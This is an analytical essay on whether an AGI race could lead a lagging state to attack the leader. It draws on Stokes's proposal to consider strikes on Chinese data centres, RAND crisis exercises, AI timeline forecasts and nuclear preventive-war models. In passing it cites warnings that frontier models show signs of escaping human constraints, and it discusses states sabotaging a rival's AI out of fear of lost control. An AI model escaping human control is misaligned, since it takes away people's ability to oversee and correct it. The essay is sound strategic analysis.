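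Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a different weakness. It requires access to those outputs, so it doesn't work on systems that the leader keeps to itself. It is most useful to a laggard now, while companies sell access to models close to their best, and would be least useful against a secret, self-improving project, which is what a laggard fears most.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay carried by the website Kritik Bakis, notes that the United States can make it harder or easier for China to catch up independently, particularly by tightening or loosening export controls on chips. Whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how difficult Beijing thinks catching up would be. Even a partial investment could keep China narrowly behind the United States, or close the gap unexpectedly.

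The American measures of November 2026 against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation affect all of these routes except second place. They may well preserve the American lead, but by the logic of Katzke and Futerman's dilemma they also leave Beijing with fewer peaceful ways to reduce it. A wider gap is dangerous only if Beijing also thinks that the gap threatens its survival and that force would close it, so this argument against the measures is not decisive. But anyone who believes that AGI will decide the balance of power should count the added risk of attack among the measures' drawbacks.

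A lagging state could also accept second place, an option that Katzke and Futerman's dilemma leaves out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends something close to this for the United States. Instead of trying to win the race or slow it down, Washington would concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. It would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A lagging China could do the same. The strategy makes sense for a state that expects its defences and nuclear deterrent to hold, but very little sense for one that expects them to fail suddenly.

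### What Washington and its advisers say

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American worry about a Chinese AGI back only to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular. The fear was that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first and use it to gain unspecified advantages. This vague fear falls short of the beliefs in Burdette and Demelash's framework, which require a large and lasting shift in military power.

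In late 2024 Katzke and Futerman wrote that the dominant aim in American politics was still to stay ahead of China in technology generally. They saw no sign that the call for a Manhattan Project for AGI had yet significantly affected military or industrial policy. Stokes notes that in May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

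Exercises run by RAND give some idea of how American policy might change in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series about the aftermath of an AGI breakthrough. The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by "AGI". Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. These were only exercises, and an aggressive response need not mean an attack. Still, they support Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about first-mover advantage matter a great deal. They also suggest that the officials most alarmed by AGI would be most willing to skip the procedures that might catch a mistake.

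Clark worries that if people who think AI will transform the world tell a government so, and it believes them, it may become more willing to attack. He doesn't think this is fully answered by the reply most people would give, that officials should be told anyway, because exaggerating what AGI will do, or how soon, could itself make war more likely.

The most detailed public discussion of an American strike is Stokes's report of August 2026. He assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and speculates about what Washington and Beijing would do. He divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. An attack to prevent a monopoly would come in the second phase. An attack to preserve one would come in the third, which is therefore the more dangerous phase by Burdette and Demelash's reckoning.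 But Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at a definite moment, or if outsiders can't see that it has arrived. A government might then not know whether it could still prevent a monopoly.

Stokes recommends an exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI, which could cover an America that was behind or one that had AGI and wanted to remain the only country with it. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes thinks that a laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His options also include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration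 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

Stokes proposes that the government study its options, including one he considers very dangerous, for a future whose likelihood he leaves open. That is still a notable proposal for a prominent Washington think tank to publish. The headlines were blunter than the report. Wilkins opens by claiming that Stokes's idea is simply to bomb the competition, and says Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. At an online event in early September, Stokes also said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

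Stokes would also have the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. This is one of the less drastic alternatives to a strike, but he admits that the United States is poorly prepared for it, because the government has not organised its spies to gather technological secrets for decades. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma concerns American secrets, but it applies to Chinese ones as well. If the United States fell behind and could not catch up through theft, its leaders would have fewer alternatives to a strike. Better American technical espionage might therefore make an American attack less likely, even though Beijing would not welcome the spying.

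One critic of the idea is William Hartung, who studies the arms industry for a Washington watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight. He called striking Chinese data centres extremely reckless because it would risk war between two nuclear powers over what the buildings might be used for in future. In Burdette and Demelash's terms, he thinks the cost is enormous and the expected power shift is a guess. The second objection is more fundamental, since every preventive attack rests on a guess about the future. Defenders of a strike would have to say what evidence about a data centre would be enough to justify one, and Stokes's remarks about intelligence suggest that he doesn't think the US government knows yet.

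### How Beijing sees AGI

A Chinese government would have to believe that AGI mattered a great deal before it attacked to stop an American one. Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy, still changing mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is for Silicon Valley, and he thinks it may never become one.

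The best reason to think that China is not close to a preventive attack is the evidence that its government wants AI mainly for use in factories and offices. A government with those priorities has little cause to fight over who builds the first AGI. But priorities can change much faster than laws or armies. Some Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, and a visible intelligence explosion in the United States would be far more alarming.

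Chinese nuclear thinking also offers a possible reason to fear American superintelligence. According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", meaning that China is secure as long as it and its more heavily armed rival remain vulnerable to each other. If superintelligence could remove America's vulnerability, it would remove the basis of China's security. Katzke and Futerman also note that American advocates of the race have given Beijing good grounds to worry about how the United States would use its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read this might reasonably conclude that the purpose of the race was lasting American dominance.

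The Shanghai news site Guancha responded to Stokes on 4 September in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline borrows Hartung's charge of recklessness. Guancha acknowledges that a think tank's report is not an American government decision, but complains that openly discussing strikes on Chinese data centres poisons the atmosphere. It calls AGI a still-hypothetical technology and the data centres civilian infrastructure. It says China has consistently held that AI should serve people, that humans must keep control of its military uses, and that countries should not turn technology into a weapon or divide into blocs over it.

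This is a commentary by a news site, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. It combines two attitudes that could pull Chinese policy in opposite directions. Doubt about AGI makes a Chinese attack less likely, because an American lead then seems less threatening. Anger at American talk of bombing data centres could make conflict seem harder to avoid, and might persuade some readers that Washington would use force to keep China from catching up. They could believe this without thinking AGI was near, as long as they thought American officials believed it was.

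An essay published in November 2026 by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carries more authority. The essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal is close to official thinking, but its essays are not government decisions or military plans.

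The essay shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the centre of Chinese political debate. But it expresses a fear of AI escaping human control, which could happen with a Chinese system as easily as with an American one. That fear is at least as good a reason for negotiation and caution at home as for an attack. It could still lead Beijing to attack if it decided that the Americans were about to lose control of their own system, since the disaster would not stop at the American border. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage a rival's project for this reason as well as from fear of domination. Fear of such an accident would give Beijing grounds to act even if it fully trusted an American promise never to misuse superintelligence.

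## How does predictable progress create a deadline for attack?

A government that has decided it must stop the leader still has good reason to delay a strike for as long as it safely can, because a strike is dangerous and another year might bring a deal, a stall in the leader's research or a breakthrough at home. How long it can safely wait depends on when the leader will cross the threshold. If the government can predict the year, it knows its last chance to act, but without a forecast it has little reason to choose one year over another.

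*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that a laggard that can see defeat coming will also see that it has "one last chance" to prevent it, and will probably attack. This prediction assumes there are no international arrangements to stop dangerous AI development. The study gives two other likely endings for a race under those conditions: one superpower dominates for good, or people lose control of the AI.

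To know its deadline for attack, a lagging state has to predict both who will win and when. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that scenarios with fast AI progress are easier to forecast than most, because a single factor, access to AI capabilities, overwhelmingly determines the outcome. But that helps predict only the winner, not the date. A state could be sure of losing without knowing whether it had one year left or ten, which would give it a motive for attack but no deadline. Michael Mazarr also links the danger to timing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He writes that the United States or China may fear subjugation if it thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence, and that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

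### How long is it worth waiting?

An invented example shows how much the forecast matters. The laggard expects to lose *N* = 200, in arbitrary units, if the leader crosses the threshold first, and a total of *K* = 160 if it strikes, allowing for the chance that the strike fails. Each year one of three things happens: the leader crosses, with probability *p*; the reason to strike disappears, with probability *r* = 0.1, perhaps because the two states make a deal; or neither happens and the laggard faces the same choice again.

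Striking now costs *K*. Waiting a year, and then striking if there is still a reason to, has an expected cost of

*pN* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*K*.

Striking now is better when this is more than *K*, which simplifies to

*p* > *rK* / (*N* − *K*) = 16/40 = 0.4.

So the laggard should hold off until the leader's chance of crossing in the coming year exceeds 40%. Here is what it does under four different forecasts:

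| What the laggard expects | Chance that the leader eventually crosses if nobody strikes | What the laggard does | Chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady 10% chance every year | 50% | Never strikes | 0% |
| A steady 27% chance every year | 73% | Never strikes | 0% |
| A crossing within five years, with each year equally likely | 75% | Waits three years, then strikes | 26% |
| A crossing in year three, unless the reason to strike disappears first | 73% | Waits two years, then strikes | 81% |

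The last three forecasts are about equally bad for the laggard, since the leader will probably win in all of them. They differ only in how precisely the laggard can predict when the crossing will happen, and that difference moves the chance of a strike from zero to 81%.

The five-year forecast leads to a strike even though it is vague. If three years pass without a crossing, only two are left, so the chance of a crossing in the coming year has risen to 50%. A government therefore has a deadline if it is sure of the latest possible date, even if it doesn't know the actual one. But by the time it is ready to attack, the leader has often crossed already or the reason to attack has gone, so a strike is much less likely than with a precise forecast.

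The 40% trigger depends heavily on the yearly chance that the reason to strike disappears peacefully. If that chance were 5% instead of 10%, the trigger would fall to 20%, and a laggard facing a steady 27% chance of a crossing would attack at once. If it were zero, any chance of a crossing would be enough to trigger an attack, because waiting would only give the leader more time.

The rule also assumes that the danger continues. A laggard that expected one risky year followed by safe ones would do better to wait, even if the chance of a crossing that year were 50%, because its expected loss from waiting would be 100, less than the 160 it would lose by striking.

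### Estimating a rival's progress

In practice the laggard would have to estimate the yearly chance from patchy intelligence. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this problem for nuclear weapons. In the model, unless the two states make a nonproliferation deal, the watching state lets the other's programme run until success seems imminent and then attacks. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) sets out in detail an early version of the model, written with Bas.

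In each round of that version, the watching state either attacks or makes an offer over whatever the two states are disputing. If there is no war, the other state can work on a bomb, which takes two stages to build. In any round, it has a fixed chance of completing the stage it is on. The watching state sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached, but often learns nothing.

If the watching state would go to war over a second-stage programme, it attacks as soon as it learns that the programme has reached that stage. It may also attack after enough rounds without news, because its suspicion grows over time. Suppose the other state has a 30% chance per round of completing the first stage and a 10% chance of completing the second, and the watching state learns only that there is still no bomb. By Coe's formula, it would put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage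 at 28% after one round, 60% after three and 77% after five.

Suspicion can also level off. If the second stage is the easier one, with a 50% chance per round, the estimate settles at 43%, because a programme that had reached that stage would probably have produced a bomb by now. But in the first case, a government can reach its deadline without any new reports, based only on its view of how long such programmes take.

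This can lead to what Coe calls "mistaken" wars, in which the watching state is right that its rival wants the bomb but wrong about how close the rival is, and would have done better to wait. It can also lead to repeated crises, as Coe suggests happened with Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary. His example of a state that finished its bomb sooner than anyone expected is the Soviet Union in 1949. Israel, which attacked Iraq's reactor and later Syria's, is an example of a watching state that strikes as soon as it sees that a rival's programme has reached a late stage.

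Counterintuitively, a state that completes the first stage faster is generally less likely to end up with a bomb in the model, because the watching state more than makes up for the extra speed by attacking sooner. Better intelligence makes the watching state more patient and mistaken wars much rarer. According to Bas and Coe's 2016 article, the historical record fits the model, since a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of it explain how most of these confrontations went and ended.

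AI differs from this model in at least two important ways. In the model, everyone learns at once when a state gets the bomb, perhaps from a test explosion. An AI programme may cross the threshold without any comparable event, so a laggard that has heard nothing can't conclude that the leader is still short of it.

The other difference is the cost of war. In Coe's version, the watching state attacks a programme that it knows to be in the second stage if

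*w* − *c*₁ + *D*(*w* − *w*′) > 1 + *D*(*c*₁ + *c*₂), where *D* = δλ/(1 − δ).

Here *w* is the watching state's chance of winning a war now, and *w*′ is its chance once the rival has the bomb. The two sides' costs of war in each round are *c*₁ and *c*₂, as shares of what they are disputing. The rival's chance of finishing the bomb in a given round is λ, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is what the watching state gets from fighting now plus the loss of power it avoids. The right side is the most it could get from peace this round plus the war costs it saves if the rival succeeds.

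Since *w* − *c*₁ is always less than 1, the watching state never attacks if the combined costs of war are at least as large as the shift in power. In Coe's simulations, these costs are 1% to 5% for each side, and the watching state has at least a 70% chance of winning. Those numbers are reasonable for the United States against Iraq, but not for China against the United States. In this model, a laggard would attack a nuclear-armed leader only if it expected an enormous shift in power or expected the war to stay small.

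Coe thinks the United States would need at least a few months to go from a decisive piece of intelligence to a limited campaign, and at least a year to mount a full invasion. A laggard in an AI race would need time to prepare too, so it would have to decide well before it expected the leader to cross the threshold, and earlier still if it expected the leader's programme to become harder to damage.

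A deadline can also produce a deal. In separate work on nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the watching state thinks it is nearly finished. The late deal is more generous to the state building the bomb, and the watching state can enforce it by threatening immediate conflict rather than only sanctions. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and keep building. If this holds for AI, a leader might turn down limits now because it expects better terms just before the threshold. The two governments would then be negotiating when they had the least time to correct a mistake.

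### How well can anyone forecast AI?

Some inputs to AI progress are easy to forecast. Companies announce data centres long before they switch them on, and training compute has grown steadily for years. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Miles Brundage argues that this makes further rapid progress likely. Researchers have learned that training large neural networks with more computing power and data works better than hand-coding human knowledge. He also sees plenty of room to scale up the newer method of training models by trial and error on increasingly hard problems. Writing in 2025, he predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

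It is much harder to forecast what these inputs will yield. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty is inherent in AI development and will probably last. Even experts disagree about what current systems can do, and researchers pursue many approaches, some of them in secret. A new algorithm can make existing chips far more useful without any new construction.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its work in 2026 illustrates what a foreign government could learn from them. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between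 late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

The group's forecasts then shifted back towards earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts hardly changed in August. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

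The main reason for the change was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their own model.

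A forecast that can change this much in three months is a poor basis for starting a war. The November methods also give different dates. The group's main model, conditioned on the new speed-up, gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028. Other methods give dates in between, mostly in the second half of 2027. This gap of more than a year would make it hard for a laggard to time a strike for the last safe moment.

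A government might act on such a forecast anyway. In the worked example, the laggard strikes when the chance that the threshold will be crossed in the coming year passes 40%. With AI that can automate all white-collar work as the threshold, the laggard would wait if it believed the lowest of the November estimates and attack if it believed the highest. The 40% figure is invented, and a real laggard might require a far higher probability or never attack. But the forecast probability for a single year is now high enough that a government that took the forecasts seriously could reasonably start to think about a deadline.

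Foreign governments could easily find them. On 12 November, two days after the update, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published a long article, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It gave METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and noted that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of judging the difficulty of the test questions. It also pointed out that METR's figure of 80% was a guess, and that the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Chinese officials could therefore know the forecast in detail without being able to check the evidence for it. Some might discount the forecast for that reason, while others might suspect that the missing evidence was worse than what METR had published.

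Even a perfect forecast of AI abilities would not tell a lagging state when it had run out of time, because nobody agrees on what level of ability would leave it unable to catch up or intervene. Even the much narrower threshold for fully automated coding is hard to locate. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the coding tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length does. The lagging state's threshold is harder still to locate, because it depends on factories, armies and politics as well as software.

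*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes wide disagreement about whether the first to build superintelligence will gain complete strategic dominance over everyone else. The paper warns that by the time this uncertainty resolves, governments may have neither the time nor the goodwill to set up controls. A lagging state has a similar problem, since it may not be able to tell that AI is decisive until it is too late to strike.

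Two governments could therefore read the same forecast and set different deadlines, or one could set a deadline and the other none. This is dangerous for a leader that tries to stay safely below the threshold, because its rival would act on its own view of where the threshold lies.

### A twelve-month deadline in practice

RAND's exercises are the closest thing to an experiment on how officials would react to a deadline. RAND's Rich Girven reports that his team has run 52 two-hour sessions, in which participants discussed nine scenarios of AGI-related crises. Predd and colleagues describe six sessions of one scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked participants to agree on advice for the US president.

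The scenario began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. The participants had no sure way to verify the Chinese timeline or the American company's claim.

Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who expected a lasting first-mover advantage were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about the safety of AI would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

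All six groups faced the same scenario, so their advice differed because of what the participants already believed. The date alone did not determine what they wanted to do. This fits the worked example, in which a precise forecast leads to an attack only if the laggard expects to lose more from the crossing than from the strike. RAND did not vary the date in these six sessions, so the exercises can't show whether a later or vaguer date would have produced calmer advice. They also put Americans in the position of a state whose rival had announced a target, and Chinese officials in that position might react quite differently.

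### Is uncertainty any safer?

Sarah Kreps, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. If development were faster and the main players could observe one another's progress, they would form stable expectations and the race might be safer. This is almost the reverse of the argument so far, which suggests that a leader could reduce the risk of attack by being hard to predict.

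Kreps starts with the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and may conclude that they should strike before the adversary gets stronger. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse, because outsiders can't easily assess progress that lies in data, private code and computing clusters.

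Bas and Coe's model partly supports her view. In it, a state that watches a rival and hears nothing becomes more suspicious, and may start a mistaken war. The worked example also understates uncertainty by holding the yearly chance at a steady 10%. A government that knows very little may change its estimate sharply when a new report arrives. If a false report convinced it that the yearly chance was 50% and would stay there, it would attack.

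But Kreps is mostly describing wars that begin because one side misjudges the other. Where the cause is a commitment problem, better information increases the danger because the laggard learns when to strike. Which danger is greater depends on what the laggard would learn. Better information would calm the laggard if the leader is further from the threshold than it fears, but would give it a deadline for attack if the leader is close.

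Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though she expects systems with some of its properties sooner. Over such a long period, governments would have many opportunities to misread each other, so shortening it could well be worth some risk. If the November forecasts are roughly right, little of that period is left to shorten. She also hopes AGI will help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate, but that help would come too late for a laggard that had to decide before AGI arrived.

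Brundage instead objects that racing is dangerous in itself, because companies and countries that want to be first will cut corners on safety and security. A deadline for attack would probably make this worse. A leader that expected a strike before year three would have a strong reason to cross the threshold in year two, and its rival, seeing the faster pace, would have to plan an earlier strike.

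A sudden leap, in which an unexpected discovery took the leader past the threshold in a few weeks, would give the laggard no time to prepare an attack. The laggard might not even know that anything had happened. The Soviet test of 1949 similarly ended any American hope of striking before the first Soviet bomb. Such a surprise avoids a preventive war before the threshold, but only by letting the leader win. A laggard that thinks a leap is likely can't count on a clear warning, so it has to either attack early, on weak evidence, or risk never getting the chance. With the numbers in the worked example, it accepts that risk as long as the chance of a leap stays below 40% a year.

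## Does a visible AI programme invite attack or prevent it?

A lagging government must use what it can see of the leader's programme to estimate how long it has left. Satellites show it new data centres, with their cooling equipment and power lines. It can estimate chip purchases from trade figures and company accounts, and it can test any model the leader's companies release. It mostly can't see the companies' algorithms, their unreleased models, or how much AI speeds up their research.

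How close a programme is to the threshold depends largely on things a rival cannot see. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of artificial researchers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials could just as easily miss a real advance, because a better training algorithm needs no new buildings.

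The commentary's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 cost much less than the leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This is good evidence that a country's hardware is a poor guide to the quality of its models. It is weaker evidence that the United States could not have seen R1 coming, because AI Frontiers also quotes a complaint that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research. R1 also did not take China across the kind of threshold a lagging state fears, so it doesn't show that a state could cross one unnoticed.

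Hardware is more useful for ruling dangers out. A country with few advanced chips can't run a large number of artificial researchers, so a rival that sees little capacity has some reason to relax. But the limit is uncertain, since the top of Epoch AI's range for the Horinger site is about four times the bottom, and every gain in efficiency raises what the chips there can do. Evidence about hardware also does more to reassure Washington about Beijing than Beijing about Washington, because American companies already have an enormous amount of it.

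### How visibility could bring on a strike

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats highly visible operations as one of two conditions that make a strike likely. Part of the reason is probably political. Photographs of a huge building site are more useful than a forecast to officials trying to persuade a president or party leader to take a grave risk.

A visible site can also give a rival an event to time an attack around. Mazarr points out that AI development has no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. A government under pressure to choose one may settle on a visible event, such as the day a very large data centre starts up, even if that event has little to do with the leader's real progress. Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing to the first working building, so a rival watching a similar site would also know well in advance roughly when it would open.

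An AI programme's buildings are also targets. Karl Mueller, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, notes that openness may make rivals less suspicious but also tends to make them better able to attack. He lists concealment and deception among the ways to make a strike less likely to succeed, and Mazarr argues that the United States should hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure.

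Hiding a programme has its own dangers. According to AI Frontiers, a state might spread false information to seem further behind than it is, and relations would become even less stable if its rival found out. A government that discovers one secret site will wonder how many others there are.

### Why a visible programme may be safer

A state has little reason to start arming if it knows that its rival will see it and attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, build a theory of preventive war on this point. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace. If the rival can't see it, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival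 knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

Debs and Monteiro, as summarised in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), argue that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because Iraq could not commit to never developing nuclear weapons and the United States could not verify that it wasn't developing them. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was not building any.

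The threat of attack deters a state from arming only if its rival is likely enough to catch it and then attack. Suppose the state gains 3 if it arms without being attacked, loses 1 if it arms and is attacked, and gets 0 if it doesn't arm. If the rival catches it with probability *d* and always attacks when it does, arming is worth 3(1 − *d*) − *d* on average, so the rival needs a better than 75% chance of catching it to deter it. If the rival would attack only half the time after catching it, arming is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 even with perfect detection, and the state arms.

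Visibility can also protect a state that has nothing to hide. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspections to spy on their nuclear industry. But they recognised that the same inspections would let the Soviets check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave them less reason to attack.

Jelnov and colleagues model a state that secretly decides whether to build a bomb. Its enemy has an imperfect intelligence system that reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", and both sides know how often it is right. The enemy then decides whether to attack. A state without a bomb can prove it by opening its facilities, but some governments would rather be attacked than do so.

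In their worked example, the suspect wants a bomb very badly, there is a 90% chance that it would never open its facilities, and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. The chance of an attack is 73%. Even when the suspect has built nothing and the intelligence correctly reports this, the enemy attacks 37.5% of the time if the facilities stay closed. It does so because weak intelligence tempts the suspect to build, and an occasional attack after a reassuring report makes building less attractive.

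The other rows below follow from the same formulas and payoffs:

| How often the intelligence is right | Chance that the suspect builds a bomb | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligence at all | 48% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% | 73% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% |

Once the intelligence is more than about 86% accurate, the suspect expects its enemy to notice a bomb and rarely builds one. At that accuracy, the enemy never attacks after a "no bomb" report and sometimes holds back even after a "bomb" report. Below that level, better intelligence makes the suspect more likely to build, because the enemy trusts "no bomb" reports more while the system still misses many bombs.

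The suspect also benefits when its enemy has better intelligence, because it suffers fewer attacks. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that the suspect might even gain from leaking information. Their more alarming results hold only if the suspect wants the bomb far more than peace without one. If the suspect had less to gain from the bomb, the enemy would act cautiously however poor its intelligence was.

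Doubt can sometimes protect a state as well. In an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, which Jelnov and colleagues discuss, the strong state wants to attack only if the weak one does not have the weapon, so the weak state can deter an attack by leaving its enemy unsure whether it does. Doubt could similarly protect an AI leader that is close to the threshold. A laggard that thinks the leader may already have crossed it has less reason to strike, because it may be too late. But hinting at this would be very risky for the leader, since the laggard might conclude that the leader was still a few weeks from crossing.

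### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

As in these models, a government must judge a rival's AI from imperfect intelligence, and the technology has both civilian and military uses. The models fit AI less well in other ways.

Debs and Monteiro get their peaceful result because the state can choose not to arm. They contrast this with power shifts that come from economic growth. AI falls between the two. A government can decide against a secret superintelligence project, but the data centres and models that bring a country closer to the threshold also earn money and do useful work. In the small example, suppose that holding back would lose the leader business worth 0.5. Its rival would then need to catch it more than 87.5% of the time to deter it, instead of 75%. If the lost business were worth more than 1, the leader would carry on even if it were certain to be attacked.

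The American and Chinese programmes are also well under way, so it is too late for visibility to deter either country from starting one. Visibility might still deter a particular step, such as handing most AI research over to AI systems, but that step is one of the hardest for outsiders to see. Most of what they can see is ordinary commercial infrastructure, which neither country is likely to give up.

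A threat to attack is also less believable in the AI case. The nuclear models describe a strong state confronting a weak one, and Jelnov and colleagues assume that an attack would destroy the bomb. They are thinking of small, precise operations like Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, which killed 11 people. In their model, attacking a state that has a bomb is always better for the attacker than leaving it alone. If attacking an AI leader might lead to nuclear war, the laggard could prefer to leave it alone, and then it would never attack, whatever its intelligence showed.

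A bomb also either exists or doesn't, whereas Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand incremental steps, at different times in different fields. A leader couldn't prove that it was far from the threshold by opening its laboratories, because the two governments might not agree on where the threshold was.

Finally, the suspect in the 2017 model can't influence what its enemy's intelligence system reports, whereas AI companies influence their rivals' impressions all the time. Mueller points out that they have strong incentives to exaggerate how much AGI will change, because this attracts investment. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) considers a government that deliberately leaves doubt about its weapons, either to deter an attack or to provoke one that would win it support. A laggard watching AI companies has to work out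 how much of what they announce is real progress rather than advertising.

### Why the leader can't simply let inspectors in

If better intelligence can make both sides safer, the leader could try opening its programme to inspection, but this would be very difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House and RAND, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian versions look almost identical, so inspectors would have to study the systems and code closely to tell them apart. Because AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces, such an inspection would reveal secrets well beyond the scope of any agreement.

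Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. The same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have to go inside, but they learn little about the country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe think an equivalent inspection of a leading AI model would probably have to expose its algorithms, its training data and the ways the country uses it.

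Anti-satellite weapons show how hard it can be to agree on a ban when a technology's peaceful use is difficult to verify and inspections might reveal too much. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning these weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In the 1980s, American officials worried that inspections thorough enough to enforce a ban would reveal too much about their other space systems, and the two countries never agreed on one.

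An inspection thorough enough to show a laggard how far along the leader's AI programme was might also teach the laggard how to catch up. This would reassure the laggard, but the leader would give away much of its lead.

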